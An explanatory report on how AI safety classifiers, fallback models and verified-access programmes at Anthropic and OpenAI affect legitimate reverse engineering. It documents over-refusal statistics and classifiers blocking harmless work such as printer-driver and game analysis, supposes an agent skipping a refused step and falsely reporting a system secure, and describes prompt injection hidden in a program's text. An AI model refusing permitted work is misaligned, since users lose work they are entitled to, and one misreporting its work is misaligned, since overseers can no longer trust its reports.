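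*XSTest* was an early attempt to catch models refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, which it paired with similar unsafe questions. It is now mainly of historical interest because it is too easy for current models. All six in Jordan's test refused fewer than 3% of its harmless prompts. The later collections are harder because their creators looked for prompts that would cause mistakes, so a 24% refusal rate on one of them doesn't mean that an ordinary user will have a quarter of their requests refused.

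None of these figures are specific to security, but another of Jordan's experiments suggests a possible cause of many security refusals. Jordan took 265 prompts that asked for something usable, such as instructions or code, and that models had sometimes refused. A rewritten version of each asked for an explanation of the same topic instead. The models answered 263 of the 265 new prompts every time. If this carries over to reverse engineering, a request to explain a router's update check would usually succeed, while a request for a file that defeats the check would be much more likely to be refused. It would also help explain the competition results, since students who mentioned exploits and payloads may have been more likely to want working code.

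### Scoring both kinds of mistake

A test made up entirely of harmful requests can't detect over-refusal. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes Scale AI's test of six models on 1,849 prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. The two best models gave dangerous answers to fewer than 1% of the prompts, but a model that refused every message would have scored even better. Scale therefore also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure, and it writes four versions of a topic to check that a model becomes more cautious only as the risk increases. This is a sensible design, though Scale sells this kind of testing and benefits financially if companies think they need it.

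Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines both kinds of mistake in one score. The company, which compares AI models, launched the index on 1 December 2026 with five components. Four of them, FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA, are versions of public tests. The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether models still refuse when faced with common jailbreak techniques.

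Several benchmarks have measured over-refusal. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) pairs 500 adversarial prompts about national security and public safety with benign ones. OR-Bench supplied the difficult collection in Jordan's test. CyberSecEval 2, an earlier version of the cybersecurity benchmark, measured false refusals on invented security challenges.

The index averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. If refusals counted twice as much, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones would score 89.3, the same as a model that refuses 85% and answers 98%. But the first model would turn away 30% of harmless requests and the second only 2%, so a reverse engineer should look at the figure for harmless requests and ignore the overall ranking.

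Artificial Analysis also distinguishes API refusals from those the model writes. It tests commercial models through their makers' services, where classifiers can intervene. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without classifiers, to find out what a determined attacker could get from them. Customers of a hosting company that adds a filter to an open-weight model might therefore see more refusals than the index shows.

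Only one of the index's five components is devoted to cybersecurity. The index's initial scope includes offensive cyber, self-harm, child safety, and weapons such as chemical and nuclear ones. Artificial Analysis deliberately started with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and left out areas where the right answer depends heavily on context. That makes the scores easier to defend, but it excludes most of what makes reverse engineering difficult to judge. The harmless requests in the index are about the same types of harm, so a model could answer all of them and still refuse a legitimate reverse-engineering request, such as one for help repairing a router.

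### Agents and long sessions

Benkraouda and colleagues call reverse engineering "inherently multi-step and iterative", which limits what every test described so far can show. In the competition data, each conversation had one request and one answer, so the refusal rate can't show how often a false block would interrupt a long session. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a refused question, while an agent responding to a break-in might skip the refused step and report that the system is secure.

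Tests that use single prompts can also overstate the problem, because earlier messages may make an innocent purpose clearer, or an agent may find another way to complete the job. The effect of earlier messages differs between models. In Jordan's main experiment, models were asked for a negative opinion about a type of institution, either immediately or after an exaggerated version of the same request that was meant to be refused. Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the questions when they came first and 65.8% after the exaggerated version. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. The questions weren't about security, but the results show that a model's response to an isolated prompt can be a poor predictor of what it will do later in a conversation.

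Most agent benchmarks ignore refusals. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing cybersecurity tests for measuring how well agents carry out attacks while neglecting when they should refuse. Two benchmarks from late 2026 do at least record safety blocks.

BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* reports on agents that try to break into 100 purpose-built web applications without seeing the source code. By 25 November 2026, BB Arena had tested 31 configurations, each a model at a particular effort level. It left 11 out of the ranking because safety refusals had stopped them in more than ten applications. Of the 20 ranked, 19 had no refusals and GPT-5.6 Sol had one. No configuration had between two and ten, so refusals were either almost absent or a serious obstacle.

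These refusals shouldn't all be counted as false positives. The agents had permission to attack the applications, but they were writing working exploits, which some companies block on purpose. Opus 5 led the ranking with no refusals, even though Anthropic's classifier blocked a tenth of Jordan's prompts to the same model. The two tests used very different requests, which may explain the difference. BB Arena's charts also have a label for verified cyber access, so some of the zeros may be due to relaxed safeguards.

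The other benchmark is closer to ordinary defensive work. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a Cyber Index, separate from its Safety Index, in which agents look for security flaws in open-source software and, in most of the tasks, repair them. One part has 131 tasks in which the agent must find a memory error, reproduce it and patch it. The charts show safety blocks alongside successes. No task requires a working exploit, so a block here is much more likely to be a mistake than one in BB Arena. However, the agents start with the source code and never have to work from a binary.

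Access to source code may make refusals less common. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) compares models with their safety training intact to versions whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The tasks included detecting a vulnerability, naming its type and finding the lines responsible. Both versions usually gave usable answers, so outright refusal was not the main reason models fell short. This tempers the competition study's findings, but asking for the faulty line in a piece of code is a much less sensitive request than asking how a virus hides itself.

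The same comparison points to a failure that refusal rates don't include. A model can respond politely with an answer that is wrong or too vague to use, and the user may not realise anything is missing. Campbell and colleagues intended to count generic advice as refusal, but a search for stock phrases won't find an unhelpful answer that contains none of them.

A proper test for reverse engineering would give agents binaries they have permission to study and run each job from start to finish. It would record every refusal, block and fallback, and whether the agent still completed the job. Running the same jobs with the classifiers switched off would show how many of the failures they caused, although for most commercial models only the provider could do that.

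### Why complaints are not a rate

Public complaints from developers can show that a problem exists and what it looks like, but not how common it is, because nobody outside the company knows how many similar requests went through. Suppose that 200 people complain in one month about blocked reverse-engineering sessions. That would be 2% of sessions if developers ran 10,000 that month, but only 0.02% if they ran 1,000,000. In either case, the true share of blocked sessions could be higher, since many people try again or give up without posting a complaint.

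Changes in the number of complaints are also hard to interpret. When REA attracted hundreds of thousands of stars in a few weeks, many people probably tried reverse engineering for the first time, so complaints could have risen even if the classifiers hadn't changed. People also complain more when a block interrupts something important or costs them money, and they may not report a quiet fallback to a weaker model.

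AI companies know how many requests they receive and block. But to calculate a false-positive rate, they also have to decide which blocked requests were legitimate, and they often can't tell from the messages alone.

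## What do Anthropic's models allow?

Anthropic doesn't ban reverse engineering, but it restricts security work that could help an attacker. Since June 2026 it has done this mainly by passing such requests to a fallback model, usually Claude Opus 4.8. It has since relaxed its rules for source code, but looking for vulnerabilities in a binary still triggers the fallback on its strongest public models. Users report that harmless work on binaries can trigger it too.

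### How the rules changed during 2026

Developers were complaining before the fallback existed. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* summarises a report by The Register, which counted more than 30 complaints on Claude Code's GitHub page in April 2026, around the release of Opus 4.7. Users said the model's new classifier had flagged ordinary programming conversations, prompts in Russian and teaching material about cybersecurity. In some cases it failed to recognise that an API user already had an exemption for security work. Complaints had been rising since October 2025, so some must concern earlier models, but SC Media doesn't say how many involved Opus 4.6. Elastic Security Labs and Quarkslab, however, were both able to use Opus 4.6 for a lot of reverse engineering in their tests on protected binaries.

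Fable 5 followed on 9 June and was the first public model in Anthropic's Mythos class, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic had considered an earlier Mythos model so disruptive that it let only a handful of organisations use it. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with stricter safeguards. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 scored 78% on the ExploitBench test and Opus 4.8 scored 40%, so handing a request to Opus 4.8 gives the user considerably less hacking capability.

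Anthropic set broad limits on cybersecurity work. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described Fable 5 as "blocking dual-use cyber work". Anthropic still tells users that Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, can help with routine security tasks, but warns them to expect "high fallback rates".

Opus 5, a less capable model than Fable 5, has looser rules. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists three kinds of request that may fall back to Opus 4.8: exploit generation, penetration testing and "binary-based vulnerability scanning". Users can still scan source code for vulnerabilities and triage security problems. In a simulated attack on coding agents by the security company Gray Swan, Opus 4.8 ended up answering 99% of the requests sent to Fable 5 and 57% of those sent to Opus 5.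 These figures come from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, which paddo (2026) quotes at length in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*.

Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September and brought the Fable models closer to Opus 5. It could look for vulnerabilities in source code, paddo reports, but requests involving exploits, penetration testing or binaries still went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and still listed vulnerability analysis of binaries as a restricted task in the announcement, according to *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026).

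Opus 5.5 matters most to ordinary Claude Code users because it is the default model on Anthropic's paid plans and API. Users have to select a Fable model themselves. Opus 5.5 has the same cyber rules as Opus 5, so someone who installs REA and keeps the default settings can use the model to scan source code for flaws but may be unable to use it on a binary.

### Why binaries get stricter treatment

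Anthropic doesn't explain why it treats binaries differently. A likely reason is that people who have a program's source code usually wrote it, work for the company that did, or are looking at an open-source project, while someone who has only the binary is more often studying another company's product. Lacking the source code is a reasonable sign of risk, but treating it as one penalizes nearly everyone who does reverse engineering.

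The rule blocks less reverse engineering than it may seem to. Cornelißen overstates the case by calling vulnerability analysis of binaries the core of reverse engineering. Rebuilding the sound formula in DX-Ball didn't involve looking for a security hole, and neither does working out how a printer communicates with a computer. Anthropic has also said that Fable 5's classifiers should allow malware reverse engineering. Under the rule as written, the router owner can ask what the update check does but can't ask Opus 5.5 or Fable to find a weakness in it. The classifier has to distinguish those requests even when both include the same decompiled code.

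Anthropic's help articles don't specify whether asking a model to find flaws in decompiled code counts as scanning source code or scanning a binary under the rule. A model can scan decompiled code much as it would scan source code, but the user got it from a binary, and its placeholder names make that obvious.

Cornelißen notes that Anthropic's usage policy forbids looking for vulnerabilities in other people's systems without permission, but doesn't rule out security research on systems the user owns. The classifier has no way to check who owns a device, so owning it doesn't settle whether a request gets through. The model itself may be easier to persuade. Anthropic reports in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. That gives the company a reason to keep a separate classifier that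 doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

Anthropic is much more permissive with source code. Since August, companies on its Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own codebases with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot prompt Mythos directly. Anthropic argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, because an attacker can try to steer the model. It could in principle offer a similar tool for binaries that returns only an explanation of the program, but Claude Security scans code repositories.

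### What happens to a Claude Code session after a flag

If a developer is using Opus 5.5 in Claude Code to study a printer driver and the classifier flags a request, Claude Code switches to Opus 4.8 by default. The developer can switch back with the `/model` command. Flagged cyber requests to Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model, go to Sonnet 5.

According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, a session that falls back from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8 keeps its effort level, the setting that controls how much the model reasons. Opus 5.5 normally runs at medium and Opus 4.8 at high, so the older model reasons less after a fallback than it would if the developer had started with it. The developer can raise the level with the `/effort` command.

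The classifier can flag even the first message, because Claude Code sends project information with it, including the project's standing instructions and a summary of recent file changes. Security material in that information can be enough to trigger the classifier. Starting Claude Code with `--safe-mode` leaves out custom instructions and connected tools, which helps show whether they caused the flag. It also disconnects MCP servers such as REA, so it is useful only for diagnosis.

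Developers who don't want an automatic switch can have Claude Code pause and ask each time. They can then accept the older fallback model or edit the prompt and try again. This works badly when nobody is there to answer, because a script just gets a refusal. A subagent, which is a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job, fails with an error, and the main agent has to handle the unfinished work. With automatic switching, the subagent's request runs on the fallback model and the main session keeps its current model.

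The fallback may not produce an answer, because Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards. If both models flag a request, the developer has to edit it or start a new session. People who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services may get a refusal straight away, because Claude Code switches models there only when it can identify both.

Anthropic says that penetration testing and security competitions frequently trigger a fallback, often on the first request, and calls this "expected routing for these domains, not an account flag". Cornelißen suggests that people who know their work will trigger a fallback start on Opus 4.8 to avoid an interruption halfway through. That is sensible for a long job on a binary, though it means giving up the better model for the parts that no classifier would have flagged.

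### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic hasn't published a false-positive rate for reverse engineering, but its billing rules suggest that its classifiers have a higher false-positive rate for cybersecurity in general than for some other categories. If a classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges for it only in the categories where it had measured the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Those categories don't include cybersecurity, only biology, attempts to copy a model's reasoning, and the development of advanced language models.

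Anthropic's best-known figure comes from the launch of Fable 5, when it announced that more than 95% of sessions in early data involved no fallback, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. This counts sessions on every subject, most of which presumably had nothing to do with security. If 2% of sessions involved reverse engineering and every one of them fell back, Anthropic could still have reported the same figure. The fallbacks also include requests that Anthropic meant to block. The figure predates the stricter classifier that Anthropic added in July, when it restored Fable 5 after the US export controls.

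Anthropic said Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives than before, and that Claude Code users should see about 60% fewer interventions per session. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions for medical and biological questions.

Anthropic compared blocks under Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 in early testing on its chat site, Claude Code and Cowork, its tool for office work. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks overall, with 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology. If those were the only two categories in the total, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity.

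A fall in blocks is good news only if the blocks that stopped were mistakes. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean that most of those blocks were mistakes. But without a starting number, the percentage doesn't show how often users are still blocked. Anthropic also kept its restriction on vulnerability analysis of binaries, so reverse engineers may have gained less than the average user, and the improvement may have gone largely to people doing ordinary programming.

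Anthropic has also measured how much the safeguards cost on a benchmark. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation, formal proofs and making programs run faster on graphics chips. paddo reproduces these scores from the Fable 5.1 announcement:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 42.0% |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% |

Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, and Anthropic attributes the 5.1-point gap between their scores to tasks on which its cyber safeguards intervened. The gap is equivalent to three or four of the 66 tasks. None of the areas paddo lists is cybersecurity, so the gap mostly shows how much the safeguards interfere with unrelated technical work. They probably interfere more with reverse engineering, which the benchmark doesn't test.

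paddo considers the gap real because each score has a standard error of about two points. That is slightly too confident. If the runs were independent, the difference is only about 1.8 standard errors, which could still be chance, although Anthropic's explanation makes a real effect more likely. Anthropic also says that the safeguards in the test were "earlier, less precise" ones, so Fable 5.1's users may have lost less than this. On two other benchmarks, OSWorld and AutomationBench, the model scored zero whenever a safeguard stepped in. That overstates the loss for someone in Claude Code, who would at least get an answer from Opus 4.8.

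For malware analysts, the fallback may also create a security risk. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides commands in material an agent will read, and the agent can mistake them for instructions from its user. A program's readable text is an easy place to hide them. In one set of simulated attacks on Fable 5.1, 64% of requests went to a fallback model, and every successful attack came from that model's answers. None of the 2,826 answers that Fable 5.1 wrote itself led to a successful attack. The comparison is slightly biased against the fallback model because it gets the requests that look most dangerous. But a malware sample's contents are also likely to trigger the classifier, which would send the job to the more vulnerable model.

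### What users reported in autumn 2026

The reports of blocked reverse engineering come from users, and nobody outside Anthropic can check the classifier's input. Cornelißen found several on Claude Code's issue tracker, starting in September. One user was analysing a network driver for their own Bambu 3D printer, and another was reverse engineering an old game with Ghidra. Neither job, as described, involves looking for vulnerabilities, so both look like false positives under Anthropic's rules. Cornelißen found no reply from Anthropic that specifically addressed reverse engineering.

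Reports increased at the end of October, as people tried REA. On 31 October, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* reported claims that Claude was blocking harmless reverse engineering with REA and other tools. In November, *Reverse Engineer Anything* (Koebler, 2026) described several people whose work in Claude Code had triggered safety checks. A popular Reddit post described REA as "not likely to work with Claude", and a thread on the project's chat server contained a complaint that Claude was "refusing to decompile anything". The account bans that Koebler describes involve OpenAI.

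Some of these refusals may have had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Around 27 October, Anthropic added two sentences to the instructions that Claude Code gives Opus 5.5. *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* (Parreno, 2026) reproduces the wording that a user posted. That wording permits original games and games in a familiar genre, but includes the instruction "Don't build a recreation of a specific existing game". Changing the name doesn't get around the rule, and users can't switch it off.

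Anthropic's Addy Osmani confirmed the change on 30 October and gave copyright as the reason, since the company's usage policy forbids using Claude to infringe intellectual property. *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update* (Leong, 2026) reports that some developers had already met refusals while working on their own games. Osmani asked affected developers to send him their cases. Clones were also a problem for developers. According to Tom's Hardware, scammers had threatened to turn game demos into finished copies before the developers could release the originals.

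Users can probably tell the two restrictions apart by what happens on screen. A cyber flag shows a notice and switches the model, while under the game rule Opus 5.5 itself declines. Many complaints don't include that detail. On 2 November, Tom's Hardware said in *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* that it had received direct reports of blocked reverse engineering, so the two problems were occurring at the same time. The game rule can't explain the September complaints or the printer driver case.

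Taken literally, the rule would cover the DX-Ball project, which recreates a specific existing game. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban* reports that Anthropic soon softened the rule, and that Claude now offers to build an original game in the requested genre. This offer is of little use to someone trying to preserve an old game.

Work on source code can also trigger the cyber classifiers. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own project. It found a problem that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard stopped it during the repair. The engineer had also run into trouble when checking whether published attack code would work against their own services. That request is close to exploit development, which Anthropic blocks on purpose, but finding and fixing flaws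 in one's own code is exactly what Anthropic says its public models are for.

### The Cyber Verification Program

The Cyber Verification Program is Anthropic's verified-access programme for security work. Until October 2026 it had one level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, each including recent Opus and Sonnet models and the stronger Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
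|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit, but an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
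| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Among reverse engineers, malware analysts gain most, because Defense Access lists malware analysis. Anthropic doesn't mention reverse engineering as such, or device repair, in any tier. It warns that approved users may still see refusals and blocks for work their tier allows.

Individuals need a paid plan and a government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask them for a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work. Red Team Access requires much more. An established testing firm might show that it was recently credited with finding a published vulnerability, while a smaller one needs at least two testers with recognised certificates, a year-old business registration and proof of recent work. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access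 with the US government. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days.

The security requirements for Defense Access become stricter on 15 December 2026. An organisation must now use multi-factor authentication and replace its API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach Claude, at least every seven days. From that date, it must use multi-factor authentication that resists phishing, such as a hardware key, and can no longer use long-lived API keys. A malware lab that runs Claude from scripts will have to give those scripts short-lived credentials instead. This makes stolen access less useful to a criminal, but it also creates extra work, which a large security team can handle more easily than a volunteer maintaining an open-source tool.

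Anthropic also requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. The ./techtipsy engineer objects that participants must give up any existing exemption, hand over a passport and wait for days with no promise of approval. The complaint about exemptions is only partly right, because an organisation that already has one for Fable or Mythos models can keep it within the programme for internal work. Retention isn't limited to verified users either, since Fable 5 launched with a mandatory 30-day period, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. The rest of the objection stands, and a passport is an odd requirement for a developer finishing a one-line repair to their own product.

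Approval covers work on the organisation's own code, products and systems, as well as independent bug hunting. A firm that analyses malware for clients needs a second approval. Anthropic grants this for managed services, in which the firm's staff operate Claude and the client sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed. It also accepts defensive products built on Claude, provided that customers can't direct the model or see its raw output.

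Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves, so a company can't get verified, build an online version of REA, and pass its relaxed safeguards on to the public. Otherwise, one approved account could serve thousands of people whom Anthropic has never checked. The restriction also means that each hobbyist has to qualify individually.

### Does a hobbyist repairing a television qualify?

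No tier is designed for someone repairing a television. Like the router owner, the television's owner could apply only for Defense Access, and they probably have no security work to describe unless they plan to report flaws to the manufacturer. Even if approved, they might have to pay extra to use Mythos, because the cheapest paid plan charges separately for it.

Whether the owner needs verification depends on the repair. Removing unwanted apps and writing a new home screen, as Claude Code did for one television, is ordinary programming and shouldn't require it. Anthropic's written rules allow studying the firmware to learn how the television checks its updates, though a classifier may flag it. If the owner then needs to find a flaw in that check to install other software, the request becomes vulnerability analysis of a binary, which Opus 5.5 and the Fable models pass to Opus 4.8.

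Defense Access might help the owner confirm that the flaw exists. The last step is writing an exploit for it, and Anthropic puts exploit development under Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. So the owner could pass every identity check and still be unable to finish the job using a model with relaxed restrictions.

Anthropic says it is working to use "a range of account trust signals" when its classifiers judge requests to Opus 5 and 5.5, but it hasn't said what those signals are. If they include a long history of ordinary use, they could help hobbyists more than the verification programme does, and nobody would have to claim to be a security researcher.

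## What do OpenAI's models allow?

OpenAI has no rule against reverse engineering, but its safeguards interrupt some of it. Anthropic usually switches models when it flags a request, while OpenAI may delay or withhold the answer, switch to a weaker model, or act against the user's account. In 2026, several users said OpenAI had banned them for legitimate work. People who prove their identity get fewer refusals, but individuals don't get this benefit on OpenAI's newest models.

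### From rerouting to trusted access

OpenAI tightened its cyber safeguards in February 2026 because of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which models need extra protection. According to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, the company used classifiers to detect suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model with less hacking ability. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic.

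At first, a flag could affect the whole account. To get GPT-5.3-Codex back, the user had to join Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's verified-access programme, which meant proving their identity even if the flagged work was harmless and they were already paying for the model. OpenAI acknowledged that joining wouldn't suit everyone and said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. The notice telling users they had been rerouted appeared first in a test version of Codex's command-line tool, so for a few days other users could have received GPT-5.2's answers without realising it.

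OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a dual-use request. Trusted Access was meant to let defenders do such work without interruption, but OpenAI still prohibited everyone from using its models to steal data, make malware or test systems without permission.

The programme began to cover binaries in April, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the model refused fewer security requests than the standard GPT-5.4, and that its intended uses included reverse engineering binaries. Security professionals could use it to check compiled software for malware and vulnerabilities without the source code. OpenAI was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams at the time, but it offered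 GPT-5.4-Cyber only to the highest tiers, starting with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

In May, OpenAI opened this kind of work to more people. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says verified defenders would get fewer classifier blocks on GPT-5.5, the company's main model at the time, for jobs that include binary reverse engineering. The safeguards still blocked credential theft, malware deployment, attacks on other people's systems, and techniques for hiding in a system or keeping access to it. OpenAI also offered penetration testers GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it had trained mainly to be more permissive rather than more capable.

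OpenAI published two sample requests to illustrate the levels. The first asked for an exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The default GPT-5.5 either showed a notice that the chat had been flagged or offered defensive help, such as a script to check for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model built a vulnerable test server and a working exploit for it.

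The second request was to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to do it and tested the tool on the local server. Neither example involved a binary. OpenAI chose the examples, so they show where it wanted the boundaries to be, but not how reliably the models kept to them.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

By August 2026, OpenAI had reorganised Trusted Access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The Stack described Red as the tier whose members may "go on offense". Only Red members could use the new GPT-5.6 Cyber. The table shows the arrangement in late November, as OpenAI describes it.

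| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Not needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| Intended work | Secure code review, patching, threat modelling | Malware analysis, vulnerability triage, incident response | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |
| General models with fewer refusals | None | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | The same, plus GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models |
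| Specialised cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

A few individuals have Red access as an exception, but other individuals can't apply for it. This restriction matters more with each release because the newest models keep their standard safeguards under Blue. An independent malware analyst with Blue access has to choose between GPT-6 Sol, with fewer refusals, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, with the usual number. OpenAI said in November that it was working on reducing GPT-6 Astra's refusals for Blue users. So far, only Blue users who belong to a Red-approved organisation get fewer refusals on that model.

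Many security teams may not need either tier. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* recommends starting most defensive work with the company's general models and Codex Security, a tool that scans code and suggests fixes. But Codex Security is designed for code repositories, so it is little help to someone who has only a binary.

Approval doesn't remove every safeguard. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* reports that Blue works without the system-level cyber screening that other users get, although the model itself may still refuse highly dual-use requests. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, however, warns approved customers that a system-level check may still block, slow or reroute a request.

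Members of either tier can't pass their relaxed access on to customers. For example, a company can't join Blue and build an online reverse-engineering service on it, for much the same reason that Anthropic forbids this. But OpenAI has a separate partner programme that lets approved security companies build the models into their own products and offer those to clients, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

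OpenAI has been inconsistent in how it classifies reverse engineering. In May, verified defenders could use GPT-5.5 for it. By June, OpenAI was grouping it with exploit development and red teaming (simulated attacks) as higher-risk work for GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI listed malware analysis both in that group and under ordinary trusted access. In November, an OpenAI overview still listed reverse engineering under "authorized offensive testing", but a later revision omitted it.

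The Blue tier therefore lists malware analysis, but no tier lists work such as studying a printer driver. The omission doesn't mean the work is forbidden, but it makes it hard for the developer to know whether verification would help. That may depend on whether the classifier labels the job as programming or as an attack.

### What it takes to join

An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and pass an identity check. They also need a hardware security key, a small physical device that confirms a sign-in. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and it may turn down people who meet all these conditions.

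Applicants also have to switch on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and ordinary email recovery. If they lose every sign-in method and their recovery keys, they may lose the account permanently. These rules make it much harder for a criminal to steal a verified account, but they are a heavy burden for someone who only wants to repair one television.

Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to meet the new security requirements. Separately, OpenAI removed approval from some individual Blue accounts while correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised, calling this "our error", and invited those users to reapply under the current rules, but didn't promise to restore their access. Support staff can't overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

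Organisations go through a different process. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, they fill in an intake form, the identity company Persona checks the business, and then OpenAI does its own review. Red also requires single sign-on, which lets an employer control its staff's logins centrally. GPT-6 Cyber has even stricter requirements, and by default its API accepts requests only from approved internet addresses.

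Daybreak is off by default, even after approval. In an organisation, an administrator first has to enable it for particular users or projects. The user then has to turn it on, either with a toggle in the Codex app or by typing `/daybreak` in recent versions of the command-line tool. A verified analyst who forgets this step gets the standard refusals, as does a Blue member who selects GPT-6.2 Astra. Some complaints that verification "doesn't work" may therefore come from people whose settings or choice of model prevented it from applying.

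### What a flag does in Codex

Suppose a developer asks Codex to work out how a printer driver communicates with its printer, and a classifier flags the request. When OpenAI introduced extra checks for GPT-5.6 in June, it said that Codex would show the message "This request requires additional safety checks". The developer could wait, or retry with a faster and less capable model. If the answer failed the check, Codex would show "This content can't be shown" instead. OpenAI later clarified that a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean that the developer has broken a rule.

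Rerouting was still in use in July, when Vaughan (2026), who writes a blog about Codex, described two possible results of a cyber flag. Codex might move the request from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.2, or it might hide the response and warn the user that their account had been flagged. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide from November still lists an unnamed fallback model and temporary access limits among the things users may see.

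Some flags seem to outlast the request that caused them. Vaughan's *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026) cites complaints on Codex's GitHub page that a flag from one session affected later, unrelated ones, and that signing out didn't clear it. Some of the same accounts couldn't complete the Trusted Access check, which was supposed to be the remedy. These are user reports, but they are plausible because OpenAI has said that it used account-level checks and that many risky-looking requests can lead to closer screening of an account.

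Vaughan also lists words that appeared to trigger the classifier, including "secrets", "token" and "sync". This part is weaker because users can't see what the classifier reacted to, and because most refusals in the student competition data were unrelated to a list of attack words.

Vaughan's advice to apply for Trusted Access before an urgent job makes sense, since approval typically takes several business days. Vaughan also suggests making Codex ask for approval before it acts, and says this makes the classifier's escalation "redundant". That is probably wrong, because the approval setting controls which commands the agent may run on the user's computer, while the cyber classifier checks the conversation. A developer could approve every command by hand and still have a request blocked.

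Codex's special settings for cyber models cause similar confusion. Since an August update, choosing one of these models limits the agent to editing files in the project folder, and the agent must ask before doing more. An automatic reviewer may handle those requests instead of the user. These settings protect the user's computer from a powerful agent, but they don't change which questions the model will answer.

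### The rules for the API

Developers who build their own tools on OpenAI's models follow different rules from Codex users. OpenAI applies extra checks to any API model it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity. It rates GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. When suspicious activity passes a threshold and OpenAI suspends access, requests fail with error code `cyber_policy`.

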